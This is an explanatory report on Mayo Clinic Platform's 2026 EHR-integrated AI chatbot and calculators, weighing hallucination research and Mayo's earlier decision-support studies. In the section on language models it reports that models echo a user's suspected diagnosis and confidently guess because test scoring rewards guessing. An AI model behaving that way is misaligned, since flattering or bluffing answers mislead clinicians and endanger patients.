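# Mayo Clinic Platform's AI clinical decision support tool

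## Background on clinical decision support and Mayo Clinic Platform

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations to help them make decisions about a patient's care. It can be as simple as a warning about a drug allergy or as open-ended as a chatbot that answers questions in ordinary language. On 3 November 2026 Mayo Clinic Platform, the health technology arm of the US hospital group Mayo Clinic, launched a tool that puts a chatbot and a set of calculators inside the patient record.

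*An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces computer-based decision support to the 1970s, when the systems were slow to use, connected poorly with other software and often stayed inside universities. By 2013, an estimated 41% of US hospitals with electronic records also had a decision support system. Most of those systems used rules, written by people, that specified what to display when a record contained certain information.

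### The main forms of decision support

The form most clinicians know best is the alert, which appears unprompted. If a doctor orders penicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, for example, a warning appears. Allergy and drug interaction warnings are among the most common alerts, according to eCQI Resource Center's *Clinical decision support (CDS) alerts*. *Clinical Decision Support*, an introduction from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives the example of an alert that a patient is about to have the same test twice.

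Alerts can improve care. Sutton and colleagues describe an intensive care unit where episodes of dangerously low blood glucose fell after software began prompting nurses to measure glucose on a schedule. But alerts can fail when patient records are incomplete. In another of their examples, a hospital wanted a reminder to vaccinate patients who had had their spleen removed, because they catch some infections more easily. The reminder relied on each patient's list of current problems, but 71% of the patients whose records mentioned the operation did not have it on that list.

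Clinicians who see too many alerts may start to override or ignore them. CMS, the agency that runs the US Medicare and Medicaid programs, calls this "alert fatigue" in its tipsheet *Clinical Decision Support* (2014). Researchers still cannot say why some alerts work better than others, as *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* points out, and there are relatively few good studies given how widely alerts are used.

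Mayo has long had a clinical reference, AskMayoExpert, which its own specialists write and approve. A family doctor who has not treated shingles near the eye for some years might use such a reference to check the current advice before deciding what to do. However, a reference helps only clinicians who know there is something to look up and have time to do it.

Clinical calculators are formulas that turn facts about a patient into a score or risk estimate. The Pneumonia Severity Index, which is on the CMS list, combines age, other illnesses, vital signs and test results into a risk class. A doctor can use the class to help decide whether someone with pneumonia can go home or needs a hospital bed. The same inputs always give the same score, so mistakes come from wrong inputs or from using the formula on patients unlike those its designers studied.

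With a chatbot, the clinician can type or speak a question, such as which blood thinner suits an 80-year-old with an irregular heartbeat and failing kidneys, and then ask about the dose. This is much closer to asking a colleague than to searching a reference. It also removes a safeguard, because the software writes each answer on the spot and no editor reads it before the clinician does.

### The patient record and the time a search takes

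An electronic health record (EHR) is the software a hospital or clinic uses to keep patients' notes, test results and orders. *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, a US government introduction, describes it as a digital version of the paper chart and also lists medications, allergies, immunizations, X-ray images and billing details among its contents. Clinicians have the EHR open for much of the working day, but the answers to questions that come up during a visit are usually outside it.

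*Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* (2014), a systematic review, pooled 11 studies in which researchers interviewed clinicians after each patient. The clinicians raised an average of 0.57 questions per patient, pursued 51% of them, and found answers to 78% of those they pursued. At those rates, a doctor who sees 20 patients in a day would have about 11 questions, pursue six, and answer four or five. About a third of the questions concerned drug treatment. The main reasons for giving up on a question were lack of time and doubt that a useful answer existed.

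The doubt seems partly misplaced, because *Clinical questions in primary care* found that summaries of already-appraised evidence could answer most of the questions that family clinicians raised, although the study covered only two practices. Time is the harder constraint. The same study cites earlier work in which clinicians spent less than two to three minutes, on average, looking for an answer. Two minutes is more than a tenth of a 15-minute visit, and the clinician spends some of it opening another program, perhaps logging in, retyping the patient's details, finding the right paragraph and returning to the record. A tool that requires work outside the record can disrupt the visit, which Sutton and colleagues list among the known harms of decision support.

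Clinicians at Mayo described similar habits in a survey by Ellsworth, Homan and colleagues (2015), *Point-of-care knowledge-based resource needs of clinicians*. The researchers concluded that most searches take place where the clinician sees patients, very soon after the conversation that prompted them. The Mayo tool addresses this by working inside the health record. Pennic (2026), in *Mayo Clinic Platform Unveils EHR-Integrated Clinical Decision Support Engine Across 35+ Subspecialties*, describes it as a way for physicians to avoid leaving the record to compare several references.

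Clinicians who find a source quickly may still reach the wrong conclusion. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* cites two experiments on how search systems affect clinicians' answers. The share of correct answers rose from 29% without the system to 50% with it in one experiment, and from 32% to 46% in the other. These are large gains, but at least half the answers were still wrong.

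### What a large language model does

Decision support chatbots use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. The model uses the text so far to assign a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

*A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to make these predictions from a very large body of text that ends at a cutoff date and includes errors and outdated claims. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the model, typically using people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and gives helpful replies. Fine-tuning also tends to make the model's answers match the user's views. A clinician who includes a suspected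 diagnosis in a question may therefore get the same diagnosis back, with supporting reasons.

A language model predicts likely words rather than looking up facts, and a false sentence can sound as likely as a true one. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a strong model of the time for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

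They start with a statistical comparison between judging whether a given statement is valid and producing valid statements. Producing them is harder, and they prove that a model fresh from pre-training will generate errors at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate at judging. Where the training text contains a pattern, as with spelling or grammar, judging is easy and errors are rare. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if everything it learned from was true. Medicine has many patterns, but it probably has many one-off facts too, such as the dose adjustment for a drug that few doctors prescribe.

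Kalai and colleagues argue that later training does not fix this because of the tests developers use to judge their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so a model tuned for high scores will guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average minus 0.8, and "I don't know" would score higher. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, points out that hallucination is therefore not inevitable, since a model can decline to answer when it is unsure.

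Developers can also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first finds relevant documents and the model then answers from them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, count retrieval among the effective remedies for hallucination, but add that the problem persists even in the most advanced models.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reader could spot guesses by their tone, using five general-purpose models that anyone can download. They asked 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once without the key detail, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of an unnamed chief. When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they answered anyway, and the share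 of wrong answers rose from 39% to 52%. Three-quarters of all the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but so were 40% of unhedged ones.

None of the five models was a medical product or had documents to consult, so their error rates are a poor guide to Mayo's tool. Their behavior with incomplete questions is more worrying, because a clinician in a hurry will leave out details. There is little direct evidence from healthcare. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a 2026 review, included 21 sources, only five of which were empirical studies or evaluations of models.

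### Mayo Clinic and Mayo Clinic Platform

Mayo Clinic is a nonprofit healthcare organization founded in Rochester, Minnesota. It treats patients, trains clinicians and does research on campuses in Minnesota, Florida and Arizona, according to *Mayo Expert Decision Advisor*, a case study by the software supplier Trisotech. It also uses AI heavily. ICT&health's *Inside Mayo Clinic's 150 AI models* reports roughly 150 models in Mayo's portfolio.

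Mayo Clinic Platform is the part of Mayo Clinic that builds, tests and supplies digital health products and data services. It dates from 2019, according to ICT&health's *Mayo Clinic launches AI platform for global healthcare innovation* (2025). At first it focused more on sharing data than on advising doctors. Mayo held about a century of medical records, and privacy and security rules made them slow to share, so it removed patients' identities and gave researchers and companies access through the cloud. Outside organizations now also use the platform to test an idea on the data, build a product, install it in hospitals and monitor how it performs, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *A unified platform to discover, build, deploy, and continuously improve care*.

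Before the current decision support tool, Mayo Clinic and Verily, a health technology company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced a two-year collaboration to build a digital reference for use during care. Mayo was to supply the clinical content.

Outside hospitals and clinics deal with the Platform through three programs, which Mayo Clinic Platform's *Advancing care through trusted expertise and innovation* sets out:

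- Mayo Clinic Platform Insights gives healthcare organizations access to Mayo's decision support, services and other digital products, with help in adopting them. Mayo launched it in 2025 and pitched it at providers who risk falling behind on AI.
- Mayo Clinic Care Network is a group of independent healthcare organizations that use Mayo's knowledge and patient care tools while keeping their independence. AskMayoExpert is one of those tools, according to MedCity News' *The Evolution of a Clinical Decision Support Network* (2025), a sponsored article.
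- Mayo Clinic Platform Connect is a data network. It links healthcare organizations, researchers and companies to patient data from which the partners have removed identifying details.

When Mayo Clinic launched Insights, it said that the products available on the Platform are trained and validated on the Connect network, which then held 26 petabytes of clinical information, including more than 3 billion laboratory tests and 1.6 billion clinical notes. This statement covered the Platform's products in general, was made about a year before the chatbot's launch, and did not describe a test of the chatbot. The size of the network does not by itself show that the chatbot's answer for a particular patient is right.

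### Kinds of evidence

There are several kinds of evidence on whether a decision support tool helps, and each is relevant to a different question. A good result for one product is weak evidence about another if the two use different models or documents, or serve different clinicians.

- A maker's statements show what the maker built and what it intends the product to do.
- Records of use show how often clinicians open a tool and what they ask it, which is a sign that they find it worth the time but no proof that the answers are good.
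- Surveys show what clinicians think of a tool and what they remember doing with it.
- Tests of AI answers, in which researchers put questions to the system and grade the replies, show how often it is right on those questions when no clinician stands between the answer and the patient.
- Timed lookup experiments show how quickly and accurately clinicians find answers with a given resource; Mayo's own example is Cook, Enders and colleagues (2014), in *Speed and Accuracy of a Point of Care Web-Based Knowledge Resource*.
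- Written-case studies, in which clinicians work through described patients and do not treat real ones, show whether a tool changes clinicians' decisions, including whether bad advice leads them astray.
- Observational studies in working clinics show what happened to real care after a tool arrived, though other changes at the same time may explain the difference.
- Randomized trials with patients, in which chance decides who gets care with the tool and who gets care without it, can show whether the tool itself made care or health better.

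## What Mayo Clinic Platform launched in November 2026

Most public information about the new chatbot and its 22 calculators comes from Mayo, either directly or through trade journalists who wrote in the first days after the launch.

### Mayo's announcement and the trade reports

Mayo issued a news release in Rochester on 3 November 2026. In the first sentence, as redistributed by Targeted News Service, Mayo describes a product that brings "Mayo Clinic knowledge and evidence-informed guidance". In the headline, it promises trustworthy information and care that better fits the individual patient, but a hospital would need test results to know whether either promise holds.

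Two days later, Vaidya and Hughes (2026) reported in *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making* that Mayo also aims to bring a patient's medical information and the relevant clinical evidence together during the visit. They write that the chatbot is based on Mayo's medical knowledge base and helps with both diagnosis and care decisions.

The fullest description, which Pennic published on the day of the launch, covers the daily updates, the cited papers, the voice control and the number of calculators. Pennic gives no source for most of these details, but they probably come from Mayo, since few outsiders could have known them that day.

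Pennic's judgments need more caution. For example, Pennic says the design "directly addresses cognitive overload", the strain of keeping too much information in mind at once, but gives no measurement to support this. A chatbot could add to the strain if the clinician has to check every answer.

### The specialty chat

A clinician types a question or describes a patient in ordinary language, and a large language model writes an answer that cites peer-reviewed papers. The chat covers more than 35 specialties and, according to Pennic, follows how Mayo divides its own practice into subspecialties.

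It is unclear whether the clinician chooses a specialty before asking, the software chooses one, or the software combines several. This matters most for patients with more than one illness. For example, a question about blood thinners for an 80-year-old with an irregular heartbeat and failing kidneys involves both cardiology and kidney medicine, and a dose that is normal for the heart condition may be too high for a patient with failing kidneys. The figure of 35 specialties also doesn't indicate how much the chat covers within each.

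The citations let clinicians check an answer, but they help only if the cited paper supports the sentence it is attached to and the clinician opens it, which many will not do in a 15-minute visit. A journal citation also does not show which Mayo guidance shaped the answer. If Mayo's specialists prefer a different drug from the one in the best-known trial, a careful reader would want to see both the trial and the specialists' reasons. Pennic mentions only citations to the literature.

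Mayo updates the chat every day, which Pennic contrasts with models whose knowledge stops at a training cutoff. Pennic writes that new trial results, revised guidelines and drug safety warnings are "indexed" next to established clinical pathways. The word "indexed" suggests retrieval-augmented generation, since adding documents to a searchable collection is faster and cheaper than retraining a large model every day.

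If the chat does use retrieval, it could be updated by adding documents to the collection, without changing the model. For example, a regulator might warn on Monday that a heart drug can damage the liver, and the warning could be in the collection by Tuesday. When a clinician asks about the drug, the software would search the collection, find the warning and pass it to the model with the question. If the search misses the warning, the model may answer from its older training, and the answer will look just as current.

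Daily updating is also hard to reconcile with Mayo's main selling point, that its experts stand behind the content. A trial published yesterday cannot have had much expert review. If the trial favors drug B while Mayo's pathway still recommends drug A, the chat could recommend either one or describe the disagreement. Pennic does not explain who reviews new material or which source takes priority in a conflict, and a hospital would want to know both before relying on the tool.

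### The calculators

The 22 calculators estimate risks or help with diagnosis, and clinicians can run them by typing or speaking. Some are widely used standard formulas. Others belong to Mayo, whose investigators developed and validated them, according to Pennic. Pennic does not list the 22 calculators.

A widely used formula of this kind, CHA2DS2-VASc, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for an age of 75 or over, one for high blood pressure and two for an earlier stroke, among other items. An 80-year-old man with high blood pressure and no other risk factors scores 3. If he has also had a stroke, he scores 5. If the clinician forgets to mention the stroke, or the microphone doesn't pick it up, the clinician gets a score of 3 even though the formula was applied correctly.

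The tool could avoid some of these mistakes by taking the facts from the patient's record. *Clinician time used for decision making*, a 2016 study at Mayo, reported that Mayo's record already held essentially all the data for this score. It is unclear whether the new calculators are filled in automatically from the record or depend on what the clinician types or dictates.

The risk of error also depends on whether the language model calculates the score itself. It is safer for the model only to collect the inputs and pass them to an ordinary program, because a language model can make mistakes that no ordinary calculator would make. Pennic does not say which design the tool uses. Mayo's validation of its own formulas would not show that the tool's scores are reliable either, because a study of a formula does not test the conversation that supplies its inputs.

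### Access and the clinician's role

The tool is available to Mayo's own clinicians and to outside organizations in Mayo Clinic Platform's programs for healthcare providers. Platform Insights looks like an obvious route for those organizations, since Mayo created it to supply such products to other providers. Mayo launched it almost exactly a year before the tool (Pennic, 2025, *Mayo Clinic Launches Platform_Insights to Bridge the Digital Divide*). The Care Network, whose members already have AskMayoExpert, looks like another obvious route. Pennic's account of the 2026 launch refers only to "provider programs" in general and mentions no way for an individual doctor to sign up.

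Gelareh Zadeh, who chairs neurosurgery at Mayo Clinic in Rochester and is a chief medical officer of the Platform, said the tool helps professionals make decisions and "does not replace clinical judgment". Pennic calls it a copilot and contrasts it with software that prescribes on its own.

Zadeh's statement describes how Mayo intends people to use the tool. They may use it differently, because people tend to accept a computer's advice even when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. A doctor who is unsure enough to ask the chat about a rare disease may also struggle to spot a mistake in the answer.

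### Whether the chat reads the patient's record

According to Pennic, the tool appears inside the main screen of the health record, but a chat window can appear there without having access to anything in the record.

Vaidya and Hughes report the aim of bringing patients' information and clinical evidence together. That could describe either a product in which the software reads the chart and uses it to write the answer, or one in which the clinician sees the chart and the chat on the same screen and combines the information.

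For the 80-year-old who needs a blood thinner, software with access to the chart could find last week's kidney test and adjust the dose. Without access, the clinician has to type the result in. A hurried clinician may leave it out, and the general-purpose models that Sadi and colleagues tested usually answered incomplete questions anyway. But software that relies on the chart would miss anything not recorded there. Sutton and colleagues describe a vaccination reminder that failed because spleen operations were missing from the record. A hospital would also need to know where the patient's data goes and who keeps it.

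Mayo has previously worked on software that reads patient records. Becker's Hospital Review's *How Mayo Clinic will use generative AI to search through EHRs* describes a Google search tool for use inside Mayo's computer systems. A clinician could ask whether a patient smokes, and the tool could find a note that the patient used tobacco five years ago. The tool used retrieval and was meant to search Mayo's internal website as well as patients' records. A more recent project, Record Time, puts records from other hospitals in chronological order and picks out the most relevant facts. According to ICT&health, Mayo estimates that Record Time saves 5 to 30 minutes of preparation per patient, and was still testing it in August 2026.

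These projects make it plausible that the new chat reads the record, or that a later version will, but they do not show that it does now.

### Record systems, price and customers

Some of the missing information is commercial, and would matter to a hospital deciding whether to subscribe.

- Pennic's description names no record systems that the tool works with. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Our Platform*, a general page about the Platform, promises that its products work with health records and clinical tools but gives no list in that passage. Hospitals use different record software, and the tool may do less in some systems than in others.
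- Pennic calls the launch commercial but gives no price. The price could decide whether small hospitals can use the tool at all. Running costs may push it up, as Diaz (2026), in *Mayo AI chief*, reported that Mayo's chief AI officer had found the cost of maintaining clinical AI far higher than expected. Diaz wrote about clinical AI at Mayo in general, two months before the launch, but a chat that needs new material every day is unlikely to be cheap to maintain.
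- The number of customers is also missing from Pennic's description. A commercial launch means that outside organizations can obtain the tool. It does not mean that any of them had it running on 3 November.

### The knowledge behind the answers

The descriptions of the launch do not establish whether the chat is AskMayoExpert, Mayo's long-standing reference for clinicians, with a language model added. Mayo refers to "Mayo Clinic knowledge", Vaidya and Hughes to a "medical knowledge base", and Pennic to curated knowledge and established clinical pathways.

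The pathways sound like AskMayoExpert's care process models, which are step-by-step flow diagrams for managing a condition. In 2016 AskMayoExpert had several hundred of these models and covered nearly 2,000 medical topics, according to *Clinician time used for decision making*. But according to Mayo Clinic's *AskMayoExpert*, it is only "one part of a larger knowledge management system", which supplies clinical knowledge through several platforms. The chat could use all of AskMayoExpert, selected parts of it, or other material from the same system.

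The chat and AskMayoExpert seem likely to share some content, since Mayo would have little reason to write a second body of clinical advice just for the chat. But the evidence on AskMayoExpert would apply only partly to the chat. Clinicians who use AskMayoExpert read what Mayo's specialists wrote, while in the chat, software selects the material and a language model rewords it. Either step can introduce a mistake. For example, the model might recommend the right drug but omit a warning about kidney disease from the next paragraph of the original.

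### The 2021 agreement with Verily

Mayo had tried to build a similar tool before. On 26 August 2021, Mayo Clinic and Verily announced a two-year agreement to develop a decision support tool, starting with heart disease and related metabolic conditions. The tool was to draw on knowledge Mayo had vetted and on health records without patients' identities, and to use open standards so it could work with several commercial record systems. Mayo would use it first, and Verily might then offer it to its own partners and customers.

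The partners wanted to fix what clinicians disliked about existing decision support. Rick Nishimura, a Mayo cardiologist, told the trade publication Fierce Healthcare that no clinician wants to take orders from a health record. Paul Varghese of Verily complained that most care pathways treat all patients alike and leave the clinician to find the relevant details, according to the publication's article *Alphabet's Verily, Mayo Clinic team up on decision support tech*.

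Varghese gave the example of a patient diagnosed with heart failure. The tool would bring up relevant earlier test results and recommend next steps. It would explain how it reached the recommendation, link to the supporting information, and let the doctor choose something else.

Under the 2021 plan, the Verily tool was to offer advice based on the patient's data, whereas the specialty chat answers a clinician's question. A tool like Verily's can help a doctor who does not realize that something needs attention, while the chat helps only those who think to ask. But the chat can take questions from more than 35 specialties, and the Verily tool was to start with a small group of conditions.

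The outcome of the agreement is unclear. Its two-year term would have ended in August 2023, and there seem to be no published results. Fierce Healthcare referred in 2021 to a tool that Mayo and Verily had "developed", so they may have had at least a prototype. Pennic's description of the 2026 product does not mention Verily, and only a similar purpose connects that product to the earlier work with Verily.

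Mayo also has the Mayo Expert Decision Advisor, which is closer to the Verily plan than the chat is. According to Trisotech, the software supplier, it combines Mayo's vetted knowledge with data from the patient's record and interprets the data much as a clinician would. When Mayo changes its advice, it can update the tool within days, which used to take months. Trisotech does not link the Advisor to Verily, and its undated case study does not show that the Advisor became part of the 2026 tool.

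Mayo's clinicians had encountered at least one other medical chatbot before the new product. Fox's *How Mayo Clinic is using real-world data to advance precision medicine* describes clinicians there starting to explore a chat application from Atropos Health, a California company that bases its answers on a network of healthcare data.

### The Microsoft agreement and the unnamed model

Pennic describes the language model inside the chat only as "integrated" and does not name it or its developer. An obvious candidate is the medical model that Mayo and Microsoft agreed in June 2026 to develop. According to Olsen (2026) in *Mayo's latest AI bet*, the companies said it should support earlier and more accurate diagnosis and help plan treatment.

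Duffy reported for CNN that Microsoft and Mayo plan to train the model on medical records, research and the expertise of Mayo's clinicians. They intend it to help patients as well as professionals. ICT&health describes it as a model for many kinds of clinical reasoning and healthcare tasks rather than a "ChatGPT for doctors". Microsoft plans to offer it through Azure Foundry, its service for developers building AI models into their own products.

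It is doubtful that this model powers the chat, because Mayo launched the tool only five months after the agreement, and in August ICT&health still described the model as under development. An early version could have been ready by November, but no description of the launch indicates that it was.

Mayo's other partnerships do not show whose AI model the tool uses. Mayo signed a ten-year agreement with Google in 2019 that centers on cloud computing, and in 2025 it installed its own Nvidia computers for developing AI models. It could have used a model from Google, Microsoft or another company, or one of its own. Matthew Callstrom, who leads Mayo's strategy department and generative AI program, will become chief executive on 1 January 2027, according to *Mayo Clinic taps AI, strategy leader as CEO* (Vaidya, 2026), and more such projects seem likely under him.

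Which model the chat uses matters because two models can give different answers from the same documents. One may follow Mayo's guidance closely while the other mixes in what it learned in training. If researchers knew which model it was, they could look up how it performs on medical questions, although those results wouldn't show the effect of Mayo's documents. A customer would also want to know when Mayo replaces the model, since tests of the old version would no longer describe the current product.

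### Test results at launch

Pennic's description of the features has no figures on how accurate the chat's answers are, how much time it saves or how it affects patients. It uses the word "validated" only about Mayo's own risk scores.

Mayo reviews clinical AI before its staff can use it, according to ICT&health, and the review can cover the model's performance, patient safety, privacy, security and how well the software fits into daily work. Mayo also monitors the software afterwards. The new tool is available to Mayo's clinicians, so it has presumably passed such a review and probably been tested to some extent.

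These reviews vary in depth. Some study past data, others follow new patients, and not every product goes through a clinical trial. A pass could therefore mean that specialists graded thousands of answers, or that reviewers found no serious problem in a much smaller check. An outside hospital could reasonably ask Mayo for the review results by specialty and for the version of the tool that the reviewers tested.

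## Mayo's studies of its earlier knowledge resource and calculators

Mayo researchers have tested AskMayoExpert and several calculators that clinicians use with it. AskMayoExpert probably supplies some of the new chat's content. The studies all predate the chat, and most are small, but they give some idea of whether clinicians find the right answers in Mayo's content and how much of the work of producing a risk score a computer can do.

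### How specialists write AskMayoExpert

Mayo designed AskMayoExpert for clinicians with a question outside their own field. A family doctor might use it to check how soon a patient with colon polyps needs another examination, which depends on the number, size and type of the polyps. According to Mayo Clinic, 78 groups of physicians meet regularly to choose topics, revise the content and agree on what they consider best practice. A senior physician editor approves the content, and specialists review it at least once a year.

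The groups start with the topics that matter most, which Cook and colleagues describe as common conditions, conditions where a mistake does serious harm, and subjects where the advice is new or disputed. In spring 2009 the resource held 2,478 short answers to common questions on 490 topics, written for non-specialists. It had nearly 2,000 topics in 2016 but 1,365 by 2019, including 270 care process models, so Mayo has probably removed some or changed how it counts them.

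*Clinician time used for decision making* reproduces the care process model for atrial fibrillation, a flow diagram in which the clinician calculates the patient's CHA2DS2-VASc stroke score and uses it to decide whether to prescribe a blood thinner. Clicking on a step opens more detail. One step, for example, links to HAS-BLED, a second calculator that estimates the risk of serious bleeding.

Writing by consensus gives a busy reader one clear answer, but the reader may never find out if a third of the specialists on a board would have chosen a different drug. The advice is also less distinctive than one might expect from Mayo, at least for common conditions. Mayo's cholesterol model differed only slightly from the 2013 national guideline, according to Scheitel, Kessler and colleagues (2017) in *Effect of a Novel Clinical Decision Support Tool*. A hospital that already follows national guidelines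 would mainly be paying for faster access to similar advice.

The specialists can work quickly when needed. Mayo published its first coronavirus content within 24 hours, and it revised its heartburn pages immediately when the manufacturer recalled Zantac. But the resource grew slowly overall, with only 21 new topics in 2019.

AskMayoExpert had 456,993 visits in 2019, and more than half of Mayo's senior doctors and doctors in training had used it in the previous six months. The most popular topics were blood thinners, high cholesterol, colorectal cancer, urinary infections and pneumonia.

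### A trial with two heart cases

In March and April 2009, Cook and colleagues tested whether clinicians found better answers in AskMayoExpert than elsewhere on the web. They published the results in 2014. The 59 participants included 28 practicing physicians, 14 physician assistants and nurse practitioners, and 16 residents and medical students. Each answered two multiple-choice questions about patient cases, one using AskMayoExpert and one using any other web source they chose.

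The first case was a 56-year-old man with a second episode of atrial fibrillation. He smoked and had severe sleep apnea, but he had never had a stroke and had no diabetes, high blood pressure or coronary artery disease. The question was which of his characteristics called for the blood thinner warfarin instead of aspirin, and the correct answer was none of them. The researchers chose this common problem because doctors often manage it without checking the current evidence.

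They chose the second case because few clinicians would know the answer. A 72-year-old woman had apical ballooning syndrome, in which part of the heart muscle suddenly weakens although the coronary arteries are clear. Participants had to say when she should have her next heart ultrasound, and the correct answer was in four to six weeks.

The study used a crossover design, in which half the participants used AskMayoExpert for the first case and other sources for the second, and the other half did the reverse. Because each clinician used both kinds of source, a few unusually good clinicians could not skew the results toward either one.

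On the atrial fibrillation case, 90% of those using AskMayoExpert answered correctly, compared with 48% of those using other sources. On the other case, the figures were 83% and 53%. Only five participants said they had known the answer to the first case beforehand, and only 11 said so for the second.

With AskMayoExpert, clinicians reported being at least 80% confident in 50 of their 59 answers, and six of those 50 (12%) were wrong. With other sources, they were that confident in only 31 answers, and 13 of those (42%) were wrong. Confident mistakes are especially dangerous because a clinician who feels sure is less likely to check further or call a colleague.

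The results on speed are less clear. The median time for the atrial fibrillation case was 2 minutes with AskMayoExpert and 3.5 minutes with other sources, but for the other case it was 4 minutes with both. Cook and colleagues call the overall difference in time statistically significant in one part of the paper and not significant in another. On their main planned measure, which combined speed, accuracy and confidence, clinicians using AskMayoExpert were 2.5 times as likely at any given moment to have reached a correct answer they were confident in.

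### How far the trial's results apply

The gap in accuracy is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The bigger problem is that the trial had only two questions, both in cardiology. Adding more clinicians would make the result for those two questions more certain, but it would not show whether the gap holds for questions on other topics, such as skin disease or childhood asthma.

The questions may also have favored AskMayoExpert. The researchers say they developed the resource themselves, and nearly all of them worked at Mayo. One of them, a general internist, wrote the questions, and two cardiology experts helped revise them. The researchers took the correct answers from the medical literature and knew of no bias, but they acknowledge that they may have chosen topics that AskMayoExpert covered unusually well.

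The participants were not typical of clinicians at other hospitals either. The researchers invited 1,474 people who had used AskMayoExpert at least once, and 4% of them took part. These volunteers already knew roughly how the resource worked and may have liked it more than most. They also knew that their own colleagues had written it, which could have raised their confidence in an answer whether or not it was right.

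It is also unclear what AskMayoExpert was compared with, because the researchers did not record which other sources participants used. When asked what they normally use, 83% named UpToDate, a large commercial reference written by doctors, and 59% named Google. The result is impressive if most of them used UpToDate in the trial, but if most used Google, it shows only that a short professional reference works better than a general web search, which is unsurprising. Every participant also used AskMayoExpert first and the other sources second, so some may have hurried through the second question. That probably explains little of a gap of 30 to 42 percentage points, but a better design would have varied the order.

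A reference also helps only when it contains the answer. *Features of Effective Medical Knowledge Resources to Support Point of Care Learning* (Cook, Sorensen and colleagues, 2013) describes focus groups that a Mayo team ran in 2011 and 2012 with 50 doctors from Mayo and its community clinics. In a short survey afterwards, 37 of the doctors listed UpToDate among the online references they used, and only 10 listed AskMayoExpert. The doctors liked AskMayoExpert's short, practical answers and that it reflected how Mayo works. But they found it hard to search and complained that it had gaps and did not show the evidence behind its advice. One doctor did not go there first because a failed search would waste time. The researchers had already made substantial improvements to AskMayoExpert by the time they published.

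A chatbot could fix two of these problems, since clinicians can ask questions in ordinary language and get answers with citations. Gaps in the content are harder to fix. When AskMayoExpert had nothing on a subject, doctors could see that and try another source, but a chatbot may answer anyway.

Clinicians' confidence in AskMayoExpert could also become a problem with the chat. In the trial, they trusted AskMayoExpert more than other sources, and they were mostly right to. They may well trust the chat too, because it also carries Mayo's name. If the chat makes more mistakes than the pages it draws on, that trust would lead clinicians to make more errors with confidence.

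### The febrile neutropenia project

One Mayo project tried to change how doctors care for patients, which is harder than choosing the right answer to a written question. It used a care process model for febrile neutropenia, which is fever in a patient who has very few neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, often because of chemotherapy. An infection can kill such a patient quickly, so doctors start antibiotics before they know the cause. As a result, patients often get more antibiotics and tests than they need.

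*Standardizing Febrile Neutropenia Management* (O'Horo, Marcelin and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long project to introduce and refine a decision aid for choosing antibiotics and tests. The aid covered the main decisions a specialist would face in the first 24 hours. Before the project, 71% of patients had at least one critical departure from best practice in their care. That share fell to 27.3% during the project and was 33.3% four months after it ended.

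The last figure is encouraging, because improvements of this kind often fade once the people behind them stop paying attention. But the project compared care before and after the change, with no separate group of patients whose doctors lacked the decision aid. Several other explanations are therefore possible:

- The team taught doctors about febrile neutropenia at the same time. The teaching could account for some or all of the improvement, and the design gives no way to separate the two.
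- Something else may have changed during the year. If the hospital had also hired a pharmacist to review antibiotic orders, for example, care could have improved without the decision aid.
- Doctors who know that colleagues are checking their decisions tend to follow the rules more closely.
- The patients may have differed. A period with more complicated cases would produce more departures from the standard plan, even if the doctors were equally careful.
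- The starting figure may have been unusually bad. Teams tend to start such projects when a problem looks worst, and a very bad figure often improves by itself.

The project also seems to have been small. O'Horo and colleagues report a P value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. A fall from 71% to 33.3% among several hundred patients would give a far smaller P value, so the researchers probably counted a few dozen patients at most. The rise from 27.3% to 33.3% could easily be due to chance.

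A "critical departure" was a departure from the practice set out in the care process model, so the project shows that doctors moved closer to Mayo's advice. The measure does not establish whether fewer patients died or had side effects from antibiotics. Mayo Clinic's article for former staff and trainees presents the project as a success for AskMayoExpert and does not mention the teaching.

### What studies of other references found

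Research on similar products can show whether Mayo's results are plausible. Maggio, Aakre and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Clinicians' Use of Electronic Knowledge Resources*, reviewed 25 studies from 2003 to 2016 that compared clinicians' use of an online reference with an alternative. Many were about commercial products such as UpToDate, and none was about AskMayoExpert. The reviewers excluded experiments in which clinicians answered test questions with the reference open, which ruled out the trial with the two heart cases.

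The reviewers combined studies that measured different things by using the standardized mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. Zero means no difference. The combined effect of having such a reference, compared with having none, was 0.47 for what clinicians did, such as ordering the right test, and 0.19 for patient outcomes, such as complications or length of hospital stay.

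If results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 means that the average clinician with a reference does better than about 68% of clinicians without one. An effect of 0.19 means that the average patient does better than about 58% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no benefit. The second effect is understandably smaller, because a doctor may prescribe a better drug to a patient who might have recovered on the old one or might never take the new one.

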